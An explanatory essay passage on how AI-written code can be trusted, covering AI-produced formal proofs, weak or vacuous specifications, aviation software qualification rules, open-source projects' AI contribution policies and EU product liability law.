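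Claude wrote proofs for 239 harnesses, each showing that the harness would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof assistant, checked every step. Nobody had to write a separate specification, because the harness already defined what counted as a failure. *Pre-QED* (2026) calls this the central premise of the method, but doubts that harnesses written for fuzzing are well suited to verification. The proofs also cover only the way a harness uses a library, so an application that calls other functions gets no guarantee.

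The proofs concern compiled instructions for RISC-V processors, so they don't depend on the C compiler being correct. They rely on a formal description of the processor and of Linux, and they cover only programs that run as a single thread and contain all their own library code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a proof for a program of 18,000 instructions ran to about 600,000 lines. *Pre-QED* considers that hardly anyone needs to read those lines. But someone must read the harness and the exact statement of the theorem, and must trust Rocq, the computer it runs on and the OCaml compiler that translated Rocq into object code.

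Comparing the new project's few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years somewhat overstates what the new project achieved. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. Most of the library proofs show only that the code won't crash, and a library that never crashes can still return wrong results. Claude also patched some of the code before it could prove anything about it, and it found no proof for some programs. But the work was immediately useful. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

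The xv6 operating system, a small system for teaching with 6,657 lines of C and assembly language, is a closer comparison in size. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify its kernel in 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, and the work uncovered 11 errors in xv6. The paper claims only to prove one precisely stated theorem, not that xv6 is free of bugs.

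Google DeepMind has proved more than the absence of crashes and memory errors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that compiled code from Signal, the encrypted messaging system, has several of the security properties its designers intended, including that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. The proofs apply to unmodified Signal code, but they cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

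### Writing verified programs from scratch

All of these projects verified code that people had already written. For AI-written code, the model has to produce both the program and its proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this on 12,504 formal specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Models produced a program with a valid proof for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus have an automatic solver that does much of the proving, while in Lean the model has to write out more of the steps. The three languages had different sets of problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable. On a related task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best models' success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

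Those models are now out of date, and the best current ones would surely do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and success rates are much lower when a model has to write those too. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report in *Verified but Vacuous* that their system succeeded at this in 7.8% of attempts at one set of competition problems, against 5.5% for the best previous result. The problems were also harder and the systems had different numbers of attempts, so writing specifications doesn't fully explain the lower success rate than on the benchmark. *AutoSpec* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real programs in ordinary languages.

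A high score can also mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that has a model write programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On a standard set of 164 short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` line. Dafny had checked that they would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but it had proved nothing general about their results. The earlier system wasn't designed to do more, so Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report such figures, not the system.

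They suggest a quick automatic test of whether an `ensures` line refers to the separate specification. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed, but the test is too strict, because a programmer can write a good condition directly in the `ensures` line. A fairer upper limit on the share of programs with a proof of what they returned is 5.3%, the share with any `ensures` line.

Even a program that is properly tied to its specification can be wrong. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every accepted program passed the automatic test, but 11% of them failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% did on another. They give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, the program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still have a valid proof.

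### Does the problem just move to the specification?

In the late 1970s Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, whose group had written the IT compiler, argued against relying on program proofs. They pointed out that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use it, and they thought nobody would do that for the long, dull proof of a program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) describes how AI has revived interest in program proofs, both because agents write code that nobody fully understands and because they make proofs easier to produce.

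De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read 600,000 lines of proof, but a good checker makes reading them unnecessary. Their argument now applies better to specifications. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people trusted seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert partly because other researchers had reviewed and built on them, yet both still had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Reviewers can't give all of it the same attention. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

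When models write specifications, they make mistakes that are easy to overlook. Tolmach and Klaus describe a researcher who asked a model to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The model stated the claim correctly except that it made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. A second model can review the specifications, but in a third study, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

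The description of the program can be wrong too. If a model reads a program and writes its own version in Lean, it may leave out what happens when a file is missing, and every proof about the Lean version will still be valid. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program mechanically, by fixed rules. Correcting a faulty rule then repairs every translation that used it. The library and Signal projects avoided this problem by working directly on the compiled code.

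Advocates of proofs reply that a specification is usually shorter than the program, as it is for sorting. The simplest specification of seL4 is about 3,000 lines long, around a third the length of the kernel. That leaves less to read, but 3,000 lines of logic are still hard to read, and a person has to get them right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to produce than the proofs. Claude's versions worked but were hard to read, and the staff spent most of their time revising them until a human auditor could follow them.

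People can also test a specification before relying on it. The faulty specification for the largest number in [5, 3, 7] correctly accepts 7, but a tester who also tries 0 will see that it wrongly accepts that too. Anthropic's project included a larger test of this kind. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description itself, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements all turned out to be known special cases.

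Testing is useful even after a proof. kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a compression program that ten agents wrote and proved correct. A fuzzer then ran it 105 million times. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the fuzzer found no memory errors in the program itself, but there were two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in another system, whose makers had announced a project to verify all of its core components. The proofs had established strong properties of certain parts, but users could easily have taken the announcement to mean more.

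A proof checker can also have bugs. *Keel* (2026) describes one that runs inside the Linux kernel and decides whether to accept small programs that arrive with proofs. Its developers proved the checker itself correct, then fed about 64 million damaged proofs to it and to an older, unproved checker. Keel never crashed, but the older checker had faults that could halt the machine under some settings.

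Programmers often don't need to write a new specification. The requirement that code not crash is the same for every library, and an existing program can define what its translation must do. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a Rocq program and generates the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. Models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken a person three months.

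So moving the problem to the specification is a gain when the specification is short, already exists or serves many projects. The xv6 project found an error in a widely used formal description of RISC-V processors, and correcting it helps everyone who builds proofs on that description, as IBM's correction cards helped every FORTRAN installation. The gain is small for the shop's discount. If the shop gets its rule wrong, a proof will guarantee the wrong price on every order the rule affects, so the shop still has to decide what it wants. Keles makes a similar point about user interfaces, which are largely a matter of taste and have no formula for correctness.

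## Rules, qualification and liability for generated code

Unlike a shop checking its discount program, an aircraft manufacturer can't decide for itself how carefully to check its software. Civil aviation regulators never accepted a compiler's good record as a reason not to check its output, and they apply the same rules whether a person or a program wrote the source code.

### Compiled code in aircraft

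American and European regulators accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published it in 2011 together with its European counterpart. The standard divides software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, Level D 26 and Level E none.

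Engineers write requirements, derive tests from them and run the tests on the compiled program. They then measure which parts of the program the tests exercised. At Level A, the tests have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take this invented line, which raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing:

`if (on_ground && lever_down) deploy_spoilers();`

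Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false in each. If the compiler had translated "and" as "or", the spoilers would deploy when only one condition was true, and two of the three tests would fail. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, instead of all 1,024 combinations.

Testing the compiled program therefore checks the compiler's work as well as the programmer's. Under DO-178C, a compiler is acceptable for a product once that product has passed its verification. Each new product must pass its own verification before the compiler is acceptable for it, even if many aircraft already fly with code from the same compiler.

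Level A requires more, because compilers add instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source. LDRA, which sells testing tools, gives the example of an array-bound check. When an Ada program looks up `Table (I)`, the compiler may insert a comparison to check that `I` is within the table's bounds, and a jump to an error routine if it isn't. Tests can run every line of the source without running that routine. Compilers also insert calls that don't appear in the source, to library routines that copy memory or do arithmetic. DO-178C, as quoted by Rapita Systems, requires Level A developers to do additional verification "to establish the correctness of such generated code sequences".

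Engineers don't have to read the whole program in object code. CAST-12, a position paper by certification authorities, describes an approach in which they identify and verify the compiler-generated code that can't be traced to the source code. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* applies this approach to one version of one of the company's Ada compilers. LDRA's *Object Code Verification Technical Briefing v2.0* describes CAST-12 as defunct but adds that DO-178C still doesn't require anyone to automate the check. So some engineers still read compiled output, which most programmers stopped doing half a century ago.

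### When a tool needs its own approval

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that an organisation must qualify a tool, under a companion standard called DO-330, if it uses the tool's output without full manual verification. How strict the qualification is, up to the strictest level, TQL-1, depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software.

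| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the team skips other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Compilers seldom go through qualification, because the team tests the compiled program anyway, but some source code generators do. SCADE, for example, turns diagrams of a control system into C. Engineers who use its qualified generator can verify the diagram and skip much of the usual review of the C code. This is probably the closest thing to an officially approved version of what advocates of AI-written code want. But a SCADE diagram has an exact meaning, so the makers of the generator could specify what the generator must do and verify that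 it does so.

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) considers what would happen if a language model replaced the generator. The model would need the strictest category of qualification, because the code it writes might contain bugs. Every new version would need requalifying, which is slow and expensive. A more basic difficulty is that, at the stricter levels, DO-330 expects developers to trace a tool's own code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of numbers in a model.

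An engineer can still use a model to draft flight software, and the model needs no qualification if the team reviews and tests the code as it would a colleague's. At Level A, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks, and a second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for that person.

Aviation regulators' work on AI has mostly concerned systems that perform a task themselves, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out how the US regulator plans to develop methods of assuring such systems. An onboard neural network is harder to fit into DO-178C than AI-written source code, because people can trace lines of source code to requirements. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, follows similar logic to aviation's and requires developers to assess whether a faulty tool could introduce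 an error and how likely later steps are to catch it.

### Open-source projects and the responsible human

Most software has no regulator to approve it, so open-source projects have had to write their own rules for AI-written code, and most of those rules are very new. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. But the researchers found policies for only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects.

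The Linux kernel's experience suggests that disclosure is hard to enforce. In September 2026, the kernel's documentation still asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with the line "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, had proposed that wording in July because naming particular models gave their makers free advertising. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors didn't know the rule, and others feared a backlash. Maintainers who met in Prague on 8 October agreed to drop the rule.

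When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued for some replacement, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told him to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembler. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes his objection to "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". Torvalds draws a much weaker conclusion from the compiler analogy than StrongDM would. He wants people to be free to write code with a model but still expects them to understand what they submit, whereas nobody expects a kernel developer to understand the object code.

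By November, the kernel's published rules no longer included the tag requirement. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still allows only a person to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a right to submit the code under the project's licence. That person must review all the AI-written code and take "full responsibility" for it. Under separate kernel documentation on tool-generated content, contributors should still be open about their tools. An AI assistant that finds a bug must also try to reproduce it, write a fix and state plainly what it couldn't test, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

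LLVM, the compiler project, has similar rules. Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, must label substantial amounts of it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act without a person's approval, except for a bot that maintains build files. It also forbids using AI on problems set aside for newcomers to learn from. Its "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the time reviewers spend on it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that AI had brought more nuisance contributions during 2025.

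GCC, by contrast, declines any "legally significant" contribution containing AI-written code under its *AI Policy*, except for test cases. GNU, the wider project GCC belongs to, has traditionally set the threshold for legal significance at around 15 lines. The policy is due for review by the start of 2027. For now, a team that compiles the same C program with both compilers may be relying on one that accepts AI-written code and one that mostly doesn't.

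| Project | AI-written code | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person understands it and signs for it | Reviewers' time |
| LLVM | Allowed if the contributor has read all of it | Reviewers' time |
| GCC | Declined above a small size, except in tests | None stated, but the line is a legal one |
| QEMU (2025 rule) | Declined | Unsettled licensing |
| Zig | Banned | More contributions than the project can process |

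The licensing worry about AI-written code has no real parallel among compilers. The QEMU project, whose software imitates one computer on another, argued in 2025 that contributors couldn't credibly certify their right to submit AI-written code while its legal status was unsettled. Compilers also add their makers' library routines to other people's programs, but GCC's makers know exactly which routines those are, and they wrote a licence exception that lets users distribute the result on their own terms. Nobody can write such an exception for everything a model may have learned from. Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* reported that the NetBSD operating system project went further in 2024, presuming AI-written code to be "tainted" and requiring written approval for it.

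RedMonk, an analyst firm, found that most policies put reviewers' workload and code quality ahead of copyright. Willison relays an explanation of the ban at Zig, a programming language project, that starts with the point when a successful project gets more contributions than it can handle. *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) makes a similar observation about 67 well-known projects. Code has become easier to generate but no easier to review.

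Some bans may loosen. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* describes a May 2026 proposal to accept AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. Hora and colleagues also found a higher share of permissive policies than the 78% in their earlier study, though the later sample was larger and drawn differently.

All these rules depend on somebody reading the code, but maintainers can't observe whether a contributor did. They can ask questions and refuse future work from people who can't answer them. That penalty matters only to people who care about their standing in the project, so it doesn't affect a stranger who sends one patch and leaves.

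### Who pays when the code fails

A contributor who takes "full responsibility" for a kernel patch doesn't promise to pay for the damage it causes. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which covers GCC, leaves "the entire risk as to the quality and performance of the program" with the user. Commercial software licences usually limit the seller's liability too. Programmers therefore came to rely on compilers without a promise of compensation for wrong code. If the shop's AI-written program undercharges customers, the shop will normally bear the loss, as it would if GCC had miscompiled the program.

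AI suppliers' terms typically offer no guarantee that the model's output is correct, and cap damages at around what the customer paid over some recent period. If the cap were a year's fees, a shop paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Suppliers have been more generous about copyright. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend paying customers against copyright claims over output from its Copilot products, and other large suppliers made similar promises. They have a fair idea of what copyright claims might cost them, whereas the loss from a coding error, such as a wrong discount, could range from nothing to a very large sum depending on the customer.

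A contract doesn't determine liability to people who never signed it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

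If a fault in a heating controller's AI-written program starts a fire in somebody's home, the new directive requires the injured person to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. It makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability through a clause in its licence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

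The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the shop with its discounts. It also doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But if the controller's manufacturer builds such software into its product, the manufacturer is liable for the result.

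It is less clear whether the manufacturer could recover what it pays from the AI supplier. The directive counts AI systems as products, but its preamble states that product liability shouldn't apply to "the mere source code of software", which is what a coding model delivers. A court might decide that the model itself was defective, but a model that gets one request in a thousand wrong may be no worse than its users were entitled to expect. The European Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. For now, the company that sells the finished product is the most likely to pay, which gives it a strong reason to check the code or buy insurance.

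The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, is about prevention. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties take effect, they must sell products without known exploitable flaws, take care over components from others, and fix security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Here too, the duties are the same for AI-written and handwritten code.

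### A modern federal compiler test?

The US government's old scheme for compilers combined a public test, a certificate, a duty to correct errors and a buyer large enough to insist on the other three. Each modern arrangement has some of these.

| Scheme | Public test | Certificate | Duty to repair | Who insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal compiler validation | Yes | For about a year | Usually within 12 months | Federal agencies, as buyers |
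| Airborne software | No, each product has its own tests | Approval of the aircraft or equipment | Yes, regulators can order it | Regulators |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | No | CE mark, usually on the maker's own assessment | Yes, for security flaws | EU law |
| Coding benchmarks | Often | No | No | Nobody |

The two regulatory schemes are in some ways stronger than the old one. A company could always sell an untested COBOL compiler to a bank, but nobody can legally sell an insecure heating controller to European households once the main duties apply. However, these schemes certify the finished product and don't test the tool that wrote the code. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but these concern documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, and a company could meet them all and still release a model that writes bad programs.

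A government could in principle refuse to buy coding models that hadn't passed a public test. But the old suites worked because a standard defined the right answers, and most requests to a model have no such standard. Publishing the tests would also be a problem, because a model trained on them may have learned only their answers, whereas COBOL vendors who prepared for the suite at least fixed the features it covered.

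Researchers are working on independent checks of what agents produce. *Who Verifies the Builder* (2026) comes with a public test harness, three services to test (two of them written by models), and a registered protocol with a log of every departure from it. Outsiders can therefore repeat the work, as they could with the government's tapes, but no one issues a certificate based on it and no buyer requires it.

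### Certifying the model, the product or the checker

Even with a good test, a certificate for a model would soon be out of date. Compiler vendors changed their products several times during the year a certificate was valid, and leading AI developers release new models every few months. If qualifying a model took a year, its users would be several generations behind by the end. Safety-critical projects deal with this by keeping one compiler version for a product's whole life, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can't keep it after the supplier retires it. Customers can keep using a model if they can download its weights.

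A buyer could also learn less from a certificate for an AI model than from one for a compiler. When IBM's FORTRAN compiler passed a test of DO loops, a programmer could reasonably expect DO loops to work. If a model gets 999 of 1,000 test tasks right, a team using it still can't tell from the certificate which of its own changes are faulty. The model's error rate will also be higher than the certificate suggests if the team's work is harder than the test.

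The best argument for certifying the product, as aviation already does, is that verification of a finished program remains valid however many models its makers used, and even if suppliers have since replaced those models. But verification is expensive and has to be repeated for every program. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost over hundreds of aircraft, while a shop has nothing to spread it over.

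Certifying a company's process would cost less. An auditor could check that agents can't edit the tests, that an independent person reviews risky changes, and that the company measures faults in the code it leaves unread. The certificate could stay valid when the company changes models, provided it keeps measuring. But developers don't always follow process rules. Nine in ten changes didn't carry the Linux tag, yet an auditor who looked only at the written rules would have found a sensible disclosure policy.

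A fourth possibility is to qualify the checker and leave the model unqualified. In the table of tool levels above, a code generator for Level A software needs TQL-1, but a tool that only checks that software needs TQL-4, even if the team skips other work because of its results. A proof checker suits this role because it is small, it rarely changes, and its makers can say exactly what it should accept. A supplement to DO-178C already lets proofs replace some tests. The model that writes the code and the proof could then change every week without requalification. Similarly, one example of a good AI-assisted contribution in LLVM's policy included a proof from Alive2.

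Aviation is unusually well prepared for this, because DO-178C requires a manufacturer to write down and review what the software must do before verifying any code. Most companies now using coding agents would have to start by writing and reviewing requirements for their own software.
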